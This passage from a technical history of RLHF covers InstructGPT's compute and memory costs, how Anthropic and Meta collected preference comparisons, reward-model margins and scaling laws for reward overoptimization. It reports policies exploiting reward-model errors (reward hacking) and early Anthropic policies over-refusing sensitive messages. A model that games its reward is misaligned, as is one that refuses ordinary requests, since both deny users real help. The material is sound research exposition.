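The two tuning stages together used 1.8% as much compute as pretraining GPT-3. Since labelers preferred a tuned model to an untuned one a hundred times its size, the researchers concluded that a company like OpenAI should spend more on tuning its existing models before training larger ones. They limited this claim to their customers' tasks, which is appropriate given the test scores.

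The figures leave out the reward model, which accounts for a tiny share of the computation. Training it would have taken only about 0.25 petaflop/s-days even if labelers had ranked nine responses to every prompt and every response had filled the model's 2,048-token window.

*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) reports 163 trillion operations a second on each Nvidia A100 GPU while training a very large model. At that speed, the 60 petaflop/s-days of reinforcement learning would take about 370 GPU-days, and GPT-3's pretraining about 22,300. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, the reinforcement learning would cost about $18,000 and the pretraining about $1.1 million. The real cost of the reinforcement learning would be higher, because GPUs work less efficiently when they generate text one token at a time.

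These are the costs of single, successful runs, without the many trial runs that the researchers used to choose their settings.

*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, cautions that figures for training computation understate the cost of this kind of tuning because they omit the human labels. For InstructGPT, the labels may have cost more than the computation. The rankings took an estimated 8,500 hours of labor, which would cost about $62,000 at the US minimum wage, more than three times as much as the final run of reinforcement learning.

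### Where the 60 petaflop/s-days went

Ouyang and colleagues don't break the 60 down, but they publish enough settings for an estimate. The policy wrote 256,000 responses, and for each one it also trained on eight pieces of pretraining text. Suppose that every piece of text, including each prompt with its response, filled the 2,048-token window. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one pass through the network for generating a response, another for the frozen reference model, and the usual 6 operations per parameter per token for training. The same method gives:

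| Part of the work | Tokens (billions) | Operations per parameter per token | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on pretraining text | 4.19 | 6 | 50.9 |
| Generating responses | 0.52 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Running the reference model | 0.52 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Training on responses | 0.52 | 6 | 6.4 |
| Reward model and value function | 0.52 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 61.8 |

The total is within 3% of the reported 60 petaflop/s-days. If each demonstration also filled the window, supervised fine-tuning's sixteen passes through 12,725 demonstrations would take 5.1 petaflop/s-days, close to the reported 4.9. Most of the actual prompts and responses were much shorter, so OpenAI's program may have padded them to full length, or the researchers may have calculated the cost as if it had.

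If the estimate is right, about five sixths of the computation went into ordinary text prediction, to keep the policy from losing abilities that GPT-3 had. Learning from the reward model took about 11 petaflop/s-days, or 0.3% of pretraining.

Ouyang and colleagues write that the pretraining text doubled the training time, which seems to contradict the almost sixfold increase in computation implied by the table. They probably measured this on the 1.3-billion-parameter policy, which they used for many such trials. The reward model and value function still had 6 billion parameters each, so they accounted for most of the computation on each response. By the same method of counting, each token of a response then took about 73 billion operations across all four networks, and the eight accompanying tokens of pretraining text added 62 billion, nearly doubling the total. For larger policies, slow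 generation would also narrow the gap between training times with and without the pretraining text.

### Memory

The number of operations determines how long training takes on a given set of machines. The machines also need enough memory to hold all four networks at once, however short the run.

Storing a parameter at 16-bit precision takes 2 bytes, which is all a frozen network needs, but training takes much more. *ZeRO* (2019), which introduced a way to split a model's training state across many GPUs, counts 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it), 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter, and 8 for two running averages that the Adam training algorithm uses to set the size of each adjustment. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this count. The count helps explain why a GPT-2 model with 1.5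 billion parameters would not train on a 32-gigabyte GPU, even though its weights take up only 3 gigabytes.

InstructGPT's researchers used Adam and the same mixture of precisions, so the count should apply to their models too:

| Network | Bytes per parameter | Memory as built (terabytes) | Memory if all four had 175B parameters (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 16 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Frozen reference | 2 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
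| Reward model | 2 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Value function | 16 | 0.10 | 2.80 |
| Total | | 3.26 | 6.30 |

Keeping the reward model and value function at 6 billion parameters therefore roughly halved the memory. The smaller total still fills 41 GPUs of 80 gigabytes each, and the larger one would fill 79. Both counts are minimums, because they leave out the researchers' running average of the policy's parameters and the intermediate results that a network stores while it processes text.

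### Cheap for OpenAI, out of reach for most others

Training on human feedback required little additional computation for OpenAI, which already had GPT-3. Anyone else would first have needed 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train a comparable base model, because OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through its API but did not release the parameters. The 1.8% figure excludes the computation used to train the base model.

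Even with a copy of GPT-3, a university group would have struggled to reproduce InstructGPT. A machine with eight A100s could have performed the operations for the reinforcement learning in about six or seven weeks, but its GPUs would have held at most 640 gigabytes, a fifth of what the four networks needed. The group would also have needed labelers, and prompts from thousands of customers, which OpenAI had because it already ran a commercial service. Ouyang and colleagues write that limiting large models to the few organizations able to train them shuts most people out, and that offering access through an API concentrates power in the provider.

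The base model's size made the work expensive, and both obstacles shrink when someone else publishes a small base model. *ÜberWeb* (2026) puts the pretraining of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, at 1.7 × 10^24 operations, more than five times GPT-3's total. Repeating InstructGPT's reinforcement learning on a model of that size would take about 3 petaflop/s-days, less than 0.02% of the pretraining computation. Four GPUs with 80 gigabytes each could hold the parameters and training data structures of all four networks.

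### From the paper to ChatGPT

OpenAI noted in its announcement that it had trained the models it deployed to customers on the same human feedback as those in the paper, but with a slightly different method. *Update to mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a later summary of what OpenAI disclosed about two of its API models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and on model responses that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. This method needs labelers' ratings but neither a reward model nor PPO, the most expensive stage of tuning. The next version, text-davinci-003, did use PPO.

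In November 2022 OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT, which it had trained with the same methods as InstructGPT and some changes to the data. OpenAI fine-tuned it from a GPT-3.5 model whose pretraining had finished early that year. Labelers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogues. To collect rankings, it took conversations between labelers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random and had labelers rank several alternatives to it. It then trained the policy with PPO and repeated the process several times.

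OpenAI warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible-sounding but wrong answers, partly because reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check them against. ChatGPT was also often wordy, which OpenAI attributed to overoptimization and to labelers' preference for longer answers that looked more thorough.

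## 2022–2024: Anthropic and Meta collect far more comparisons

InstructGPT's labelers ranked responses to requests that other people had typed. In April 2022, a month after the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic described an assistant that it had trained on live conversations between labelers and a model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) used about 162,000 comparisons. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 a year later.

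### Conversations with two replies

At each turn, an Anthropic labeler wrote a message, saw two replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from that reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Because the labelers wrote the prompts, Anthropic did not need thousands of customers to provide them. For reinforcement learning, Anthropic also had a language model read about ten good messages at a time and write more like them. The model wrote 369,000 of the 506,000 prompts, and policies learned about as efficiently from these as from the labelers' own.

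Anthropic also did without demonstrations. Its researchers put sample dialogues with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant before the base model's input, then trained the model to make the same predictions without the dialogues. Reinforcement learning started from this model.

Labelers worked on two separate tasks. For helpfulness, they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For harmlessness, they did "red-teaming", trying to provoke bad behavior such as toxic language or help with planning a bank robbery. They picked the more harmful reply to make the conversation as harmful as possible, and the reward model was trained to score the other one higher.

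| Where the replies came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The model before any training on comparisons | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, with an early reward model picking the best of several replies (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies trained with reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 0 |

Picking the worse reply caused a problem that the researchers noticed only later. After a red-teaming conversation turned bad, the data rarely contained a good answer to a harmful request, so the reward model learned what to avoid and little else. A flat refusal already scored near the top. Some early policies gave the same exaggerated response to every remotely sensitive message, recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic trained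 its initial models on human comparisons of helpfulness alone and used a model instead of people to judge harmlessness.

### Labelers chosen for their writing

Bai and colleagues chose annotators by how well they wrote, whereas OpenAI had tested whether candidates agreed with its researchers. They reasoned that someone who has interesting conversations with a model is probably also a good judge of its replies. They opened the task to experienced US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and found that about 20 of them produced 80% of the data. They kept the workers whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. Together with recruits from Upwork, these workers formed a regular team of about 30.

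When the researchers judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the labelers only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in the summarization project. A sample of 320 has a margin of error of about 5 points, so chance does not explain the gap. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was harder than usual, because their reward models also did several points worse on it than on the rest of the test set. The missing screening test probably lowered agreement as well.

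Agreement is also a poor measure of a labeler in open conversation. When the team tried having labelers review each other's choices, people who raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores because the replies were harder to tell apart, so a labeler could have raised their score by asking easier questions.

Some of the errors were clear, though. Lying did not count as helpful under the instructions, but few labelers checked facts, and they often preferred replies with broken web links.

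### New comparisons for a new policy

As a policy improves, it produces responses unlike those its reward model was trained on, and reinforcement learning favors any that the reward model scores too high.

Bai and colleagues measured this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first model and scored its replies with both. The two scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second, which means the policy was exploiting errors specific to the first. The test probably detects the problem late, since two reward models trained on the same labelers' choices will share some errors.

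To fix this, the researchers put their latest policies into the chat program roughly once a week for about five weeks and had labelers compare the replies. Each time, they added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and policies from scratch. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's replies less varied, so they put several versions into the program at once.

A controlled test suggests that the weekly updates helped. One policy was trained on 44,000 early comparisons, and another on a mixture of the same size, with about 15,000 from each row of the table above. Labelers preferred the second policy, and the gain can't be explained by the number of comparisons. Some of it may not have come from the weekly updates, because a third of the mixture used replies that a reward model had picked from 16 candidates, and Bai and colleagues thought that the labelers had probably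 improved over the project.

Later comparisons were also harder to learn from, because two good replies differ less than two mediocre ones. The final reward model predicted 74% of labelers' choices on the early data, 70% on the second kind and 67% on replies from the trained policies.

### Small models lost abilities and large ones did not

Anthropic trained reward models in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On the helpfulness data, this formula roughly fits their accuracy:

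$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

Here *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the comparisons adds 1 point of accuracy and doubling the parameters adds half a point. Going from 6 billion parameters, the size of InstructGPT's reward model, to 52 billion would add only 1.5 points.

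Larger reward models also had the advantage that policies took longer to exploit them. When each policy trained against a reward model of its own size, the small policies ended up giving replies that the 52-billion-parameter reward model scored poorly. OpenAI had found its 6-billion-parameter reward model good enough in preliminary experiments, which is compatible with Anthropic's result because most of Anthropic's reward models were far smaller.

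Model size had its most visible effect on the policies' other abilities. Bai and colleagues tested them on trivia, exam questions, common sense and completing passages of text. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters got worse after training on human feedback, sometimes much worse. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt contained no worked examples, and did about as well as before when it contained some. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, was the exception. Results on Python programming followed the same pattern, although for the largest model, adding a few coding examples to the prompt helped slightly more than the training had.

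Bai and colleagues remark that work on small models alone could have led researchers to the wrong conclusion. But this is weaker evidence that the method needs large models than it looks, because nearly all the comparisons were of replies written by 52-billion-parameter models. The small policies therefore learned from a reward model trained on little text like theirs, which may account for some of their losses. The test format also listed the possible answers in the prompt, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

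Even InstructGPT's largest policy lost much of its ability to translate when its fine-tuning included no pretraining text, so a large model did not guarantee a low alignment tax. Bai and colleagues did not test translation, and they skipped the training on demonstrations that may have caused part of InstructGPT's losses. Their threshold of 10 billion parameters therefore describes only the models and tests they used.

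The small policies did get better at the task itself. Labelers preferred them to their untrained versions even at less than a fiftieth of the largest model's size. But the small models lacked the capacity to learn the task without getting worse at something else.

### Meta's weekly batches

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and let anyone download the parameters of the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained both the base models and the chat versions.

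Meta's labelers also wrote a message and chose between two responses, which came from different versions of the model. Meta used pairs because it wanted as many different prompts as possible from the same amount of labor. OpenAI had instead collected up to nine responses to each prompt, which gives more pairs but less variety in prompts.

Meta collected its comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first contained 5,561 and the last 249,356. The total was 1,418,091, nearly nine times Anthropic's. Meta kept adding labelers, and they got faster with practice. If each comparison took only two minutes, including writing the message, the last batch would have kept about 200 people working full-time for a week.

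Touvron and colleagues collected new comparisons before every new version of the chat model for the same reason as Anthropic. They had found that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on responses from a model not represented in its training data. Each batch included responses from the newest model and the previous one, so they could use the same labels to check whether the model had improved.

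As the models improved, labelers increasingly found the two responses nearly equal. A reward model learns very little from such a comparison. Meta asked its labelers to write progressively harder prompts, on which the model still made visible mistakes.

### Graded choices and a margin

Labelers also recorded how much better their choice was, on four levels from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta added the strength of the preference to the loss that InstructGPT's reward model had used:

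$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $m$ is a margin that depends on the labeler's verdict. If the chosen response scores one point higher and there is no margin, the penalty is 0.31. If the labeler called it significantly better and the margin is 1, the lead counts as zero and the penalty is 0.69. With a margin of 3, the lead counts as a deficit of two points and the penalty is 2.13. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart when the labeler saw a large difference.

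Meta tested two sets of margins on the helpfulness comparisons:

| Labeler's verdict | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small margin | Accuracy, large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
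| All | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The margin raised the reward model's overall accuracy by half a point. Accuracy depended much more on how different the labelers judged the two responses to be, ranging from about 80% on clear differences to barely above guessing on near-ties. Meta's test included many near-ties, which also explains why its reward model looks less accurate than InstructGPT's, which scored 72%.

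With the margin, the gaps between scores no longer translate into Bradley-Terry probabilities. Touvron and colleagues found that the scores moved toward two extremes, especially with the large margin, and warned that PPO can be sensitive to such a shift.

### One reward model for help, another for safety

Anthropic's data had shown a strong conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than guessing on the harmlessness ones, and vice versa. Large reward models handled a mixture of the two better. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times the weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 points for the smallest reward model and by 1.5 for the largest.

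Meta instead trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Both started from versions of the chat model so that they would contain the same information as the policy. A reward model that lacked this information might give high scores to invented facts. The helpfulness model was 7 percentage points more accurate than the safety model on helpfulness comparisons, while the safety model led by less than 2 points on safety comparisons.

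In the safety comparisons, labelers also marked whether each response was safe. When Meta trained the safety model to predict these marks as well, the share of unsafe responses it caught rose from 73% to 90%. During PPO, Meta used the safety score for prompts tagged as risky and for any response with a safety score below 0.15. It used the helpfulness score in all other cases.

### Training on the best of several responses

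Meta produced five successive versions of the chat model with reinforcement learning, using only rejection sampling until the fourth. In rejection sampling, the latest model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model picks the best, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model on that response as if a labeler had written it. The model learns to write the better response at the first attempt, unlike WebGPT, which had to write many answers to every user's question.

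The more responses rejection sampling draws, the further the best one is likely to score above the typical one. But they all come from one fixed version of the model, whereas PPO updates the model after each batch and samples again. Repeating rejection sampling with each new version of the model makes the two methods more alike. Rejection sampling is easier to run than PPO because generating responses, scoring them and training on them can be separate jobs, and it needs no value function.

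Meta trained the third version only on samples from the second, and it got worse at some things, such as writing poems that rhymed. For later versions, Meta added the best responses from all the earlier ones to the training data, which fixed the problem.

In the last stage, Meta ran PPO after rejection sampling. Each round of 512 responses took about 330 seconds with the 70-billion-parameter model, and each run lasted 200 to 400 rounds, or 18 to 37 hours.

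Meta used rejection sampling only with its largest model and trained the smaller ones on that model's responses. The smaller models learned to be good assistants, but with help from a model up to ten times their size. This is a different kind of dependence from the one in Anthropic's tests.

In the final evaluation, labelers preferred the 70-billion-parameter model to ChatGPT on 36% of prompts and rated the two equal on 31.5%. The prompts included no programming or reasoning tasks.

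### Why Meta stopped buying demonstrations

Many of the Llama 2 researchers initially favored demonstrations, since each one contains far more information than a choice between two responses. The model did better with the first several thousand demonstrations than with millions of examples from other organizations' datasets. But Meta stopped after collecting 27,540. When the team examined 180 examples by hand, the model's responses were often as good as the labelers'.

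Touvron and colleagues give several reasons for spending the labelers' time on comparisons from that point. Labelers write with varying skill, and a model that imitates them learns from the bad demonstrations as well as the good ones. It also can't become better than the best writers. Comparisons avoid that limit, and the researchers believed that labelers' judgments vary less than their writing. The researchers also found reinforcement learning cheap and quick for what it achieved.

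Anthropic has some evidence on the second point. It hired professional writers to compose ideal replies, and labelers preferred the assistant's replies 56% of the time. Bai and colleagues advise caution because many of the writers' prompts were easy. Meta's labelers were not very consistent. In the final evaluation, their agreement on helpfulness ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

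Neither company tested writing against comparing with equal hours spent on each. The test on book passages is still the closest to this, and Meta's experience fits its result.

### Estimates of the cost

Meta has not published what it paid for the comparisons. Lambert, who wrote the textbook, first estimated about $25 million at market rates, in *llama 2 from meta* in his newsletter, Interconnects. He had treated each turn of a conversation as a separate prompt, so in *Llama 2 follow-up* he allowed for four turns per prompt and lowered the estimate to about $8 million, or $5.60 per comparison. He estimated $20 million to $45 million for the whole project.

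*The Economics of Alignment*, a post on a personal blog, assumes a price of 30 to 67 cents per comparison, or only $300,000 to $670,000 for a million. The upper price is what *RLAIF vs. RLHF* had estimated for comparing two short summaries of a Reddit post, a smaller job than the one Meta's labelers did. They read about 375 new words per turn, if a token is three quarters of a word. At the same price per word, each comparison would cost 82 cents, and all 1.4 million would cost about $1.2 million, not counting any payment for writing the messages. Meta probably spent more than that. Lambert's estimate of $8 million is plausible, but it rests on market prices that Meta may not have paid.

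### What Llama 3 kept

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's next generation of models, which have up to 405 billion parameters. Labelers still chose between responses from two different models and graded the choice on four levels. Meta still trained a reward model and used it for rejection sampling, now with 10 to 30 responses per prompt. It repeated the cycle of collecting and training six times.

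For Llama 3, Meta dropped the margin from the reward model's loss because it had stopped helping much as the data grew. It also replaced PPO with DPO, which needs less computation and did better in Meta's tests. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons but used mainly the newest ones for DPO, because their responses were closer to what the current model wrote.

Labelers' one new task was to sometimes edit the response they had chosen or tell the model how to improve it. This gave three ranked responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Anthropic had also let some of its labelers edit replies. An edited response is partly a demonstration, but it takes less work than writing one from scratch.

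Meta trained only on comparisons that labelers had marked "better" or "significantly better", so it paid for comparisons that it then discarded. In the summarization project, leaving out low-confidence comparisons had made the reward model worse, but this may have mattered less for Meta because it had far more data. Interconnects guesses, from the Llama 2 figures and rumors, that Meta spent $10 million to $20 million or more on comparisons for a later model.

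Most of the text for supervised fine-tuning now came from models. On programming tasks, the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions improved greatly when trained on a larger model's output. The 405-billion-parameter version had no larger model to learn from, and training on its own output did not help until Meta ran the generated programs and kept only those that passed the tests.

### Three systems compared

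InstructGPT's data is counted in rankings, while Anthropic's and Meta's is counted in comparisons. Comparisons from one conversation share its earlier turns, so they overlap, as pairs from one ranking do. At about four comparisons per conversation, Anthropic's came from roughly 40,000 conversations and Meta's from roughly 360,000, compared with InstructGPT's 33,207 ranked prompts.

| | InstructGPT (2022) | Anthropic's assistant (2022) | Llama 2 (2023) |
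|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments for the reward model | 33,207 rankings of 4 to 9 responses | About 162,000 comparisons of two replies | 1,418,091 comparisons of two responses |
| Demonstrations for training | 12,725 | None | 27,540 |
| Labelers | About 40 | About 30 regulars, plus others mainly for red-teaming | Number not published |
| Reward model | One, with 6 billion parameters | Seven sizes, up to 52 billion | Two, trained at sizes up to 70 billion |
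| Rounds of collection | Mostly responses from supervised models, some from PPO policies | Two early stages, then roughly weekly updates for about five weeks | 14 weekly batches, for five versions of the chat model |

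## 2022–2026: What limits a reward model: data, size and mistaken labels

Meta had 1.4 million comparisons for its reward models, but in its helpfulness tests the models still ranked more than a third of pairs differently from labelers. Part of this error comes from too few comparisons or too small a network, and a laboratory can reduce it by spending more. Another part comes from the labels. If labelers favor long or flattering answers, buying more of their labels trains the reward model to score such answers highly more reliably.

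### A reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimization with people is expensive because each measurement takes many judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized responses against a proxy, using either best-of-*n* or PPO, and checked the gold score along the way.

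The gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the curves, where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

*R* is the average gold score, with the starting policy set to zero. The coefficient α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly further optimization reduces the gain. Both depend on the method and on the proxy. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so it can be calculated from *n* alone.

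Gao and colleagues plot their fitted coefficients without listing them, so this example uses invented values: α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-*n*, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.25 for reinforcement learning.

| *d* | KL divergence (nats) | Responses needed for best-of-*n* | Gold score, best-of-*n* | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
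| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 64 | Out of reach | – | 0.64 |
| 12 | 144 | Out of reach | – | −0.25 |

In this example, picking the best of 147 responses gives the largest improvement, and picking the best of 22,000 gives only three quarters as much. Reinforcement learning peaks later and ends up worse than the untrained policy. In the real experiments, too, reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to reach the same quality, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

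The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23. The gold model gave it 0.48. Out of 1,000, the proxy's top choice described a tornado full of sharp debris, which scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the gold model. Out of 30,000, its top choice explained how a pothole lets in water and damages passing vehicles. The proxy gave this answer 0.95, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than it gave the sponge. The gold model imitates labelers imperfectly, and the experiment can't detect the errors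 it passes on to every proxy.

At a given KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had about the same gold score as those trained without it, so the penalty's effect resembled stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty in InstructGPT kept the policy from moving too far from its starting model but did not make the reward model more reliable.

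Overoptimization also occurs in methods without a reward model, such as DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. Correcting for length changed the curves, but performance still declined.

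### Why quality falls instead of leveling off

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose a response's true quality and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Responses that the proxy scores 2 points above the mean will then average only 1 point above the mean in true quality, and the other point is error. Choosing responses with higher scores still improves quality, but by half as much as the scores rise.

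Quality falls only if the proxy errs in a particular direction as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy then produces answers far longer than any in that data, and the score keeps rising after the extra length has stopped helping.

New comparisons of the policy's latest responses correct this second kind of error. If training covers the distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round, the formula predicts an additional gain of β*d* log *k*. With the invented coefficients, a single run to *d* = 8 scores 0.64, while four runs of length 2 score 4 × 0.85, or about 3.4. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every round starts with the same coefficients and that the distances add up. Still, it suggests why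 Anthropic and Meta kept collecting comparisons in weekly batches instead of buying them all at the start.

### What more data and larger reward models changed

Larger proxies reached higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while β fell steadily with size. With a larger reward model, the policy therefore improved at about the same initial rate but could be optimized further before its quality fell.

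More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, and larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to start improving. New comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. Training once on 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, training on them four times gave 0.684, and training once on 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

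The researchers also compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. At these two sizes, the larger policy was therefore no quicker to exploit the proxy.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the coefficients change with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one for the best achievable result:

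$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* is the KL divergence allowed, σ is the spread in true quality between responses, and *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses and provide no information about any others. At most, the data can identify the best of those 2*M*. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of *N* random responses lies at most about √(2 log *N*) standard deviations above the average, and this limit grows very slowly with *N*.

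They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on *M* comparisons, with *M* ranging from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. A curve based on log *M* explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain for that proxy, but both curves flatten as *M* grows. Under the square-root rule, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million takes a hundred times as many additional comparisons as going from 1,000 to 10,000, and raises the peak gold score by about 20% less.

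The peak still grew in roughly the same way when Aouad and colleagues added the random label noise that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, which changed about a third of the labels. They selected and reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, so the rule remains untested for full reinforcement learning. It is also untested for human labels.

### Larger policies gained less

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models with 9, 32 and about 200 billion parameters. They used real tasks, emphasizing mathematics, programming and science questions. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, reinforcement learning raised average scores on these tasks by 4.4% for the smallest policy and 1.9% for the largest.

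A larger reward model helped somewhat. The table shows the 9-billion-parameter policy's average score on five tests of reasoning and knowledge after training with PPO. Its average before reinforcement learning was 50.7.

| Responses sampled per prompt | 9-billion-parameter reward model | 32-billion-parameter reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |

Sampling four times as many responses added 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and almost nothing with the larger one. On AlignBench, a test of general helpfulness in Chinese, the policy trained with the smaller reward model scored higher. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger reward model had learned the noise in people's preferences.

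More prompts did not help much either. The researchers collected over 200,000 for reinforcement learning, and the reward rose throughout, but scores on most reasoning tests improved quickly and barely rose after that. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that raising the amount of newly collected training prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% lowered overall performance, and attributes this to a shortage of good prompts.

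The reward model benefited more from extra data than the policy did. Hou and colleagues trained reward models on up to 11,000 mathematics questions with as many as 40 solutions each. For the same total number of solutions, covering more questions worked better than adding solutions per question. This supports Meta's choice of more prompts over more responses to each, although Hou's labels recorded whether answers were correct, not which ones people preferred.

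Hou and colleagues conclude that RLHF in its current form does not scale as well as pretraining. Their results fit this conclusion, but a strong policy also has less room to improve on the same tests, and they kept the reward model fixed as the policy grew.

### Fifteen million votes

Researchers can get far more comparisons by using votes that people have already cast. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, paired answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. This gave them 15 million comparisons, ten times as many as Meta had, with no labelers to pay. They used these comparisons to train reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

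The effect of more data depended on what the test measured. With more data, all the models got steadily better at spotting answers with deliberate flaws, such as an inserted factual error or a well-written reply to a different question. On tests with a correct answer, such as mathematics and programming, the 72-billion-parameter model kept improving, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on a few, and the smallest model improved on none. On tests of what people or GPT-4 preferred, more data didn't help any of the models.

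Answer length partly explains this last result. Early in training, a model predicted 82% of votes correctly when the preferred answer was the longer one and only 57% when it was the shorter. As the model learned to rely less on length, its accuracy stayed about level in the first case and rose in the second. Many of the preference tests still favored longer answers, so a less biased model could score lower on them. When Wang and colleagues controlled for length and formatting, the largest model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests, but additional training data still brought no gain, which they do not explain.

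The source of the votes mattered too. Reward models trained on 800,000 comparisons from a single site scored 84.4 on the RewardBench benchmark with StackExchange data, 77.0 with Reddit data and 69.0 with Quora data. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board scored 83.3, so what it learned from votes on mathematics carried over to quite different subjects.

Votes can replace some paid labels. Wang and colleagues took the 72-billion-parameter model already trained on votes and continued training it on about 7,000 comparisons from trained labelers. It chose the correct answer 77.2% of the time on one mathematics test, compared with 69.9% for a model trained without the votes. A model trained on a public set of about 800,000 comparisons, also without the votes, scored 79.4%. The votes helped less on a second mathematics test, where the model trained on the larger set stayed 10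 points ahead.

### Fewer pairs, better chosen

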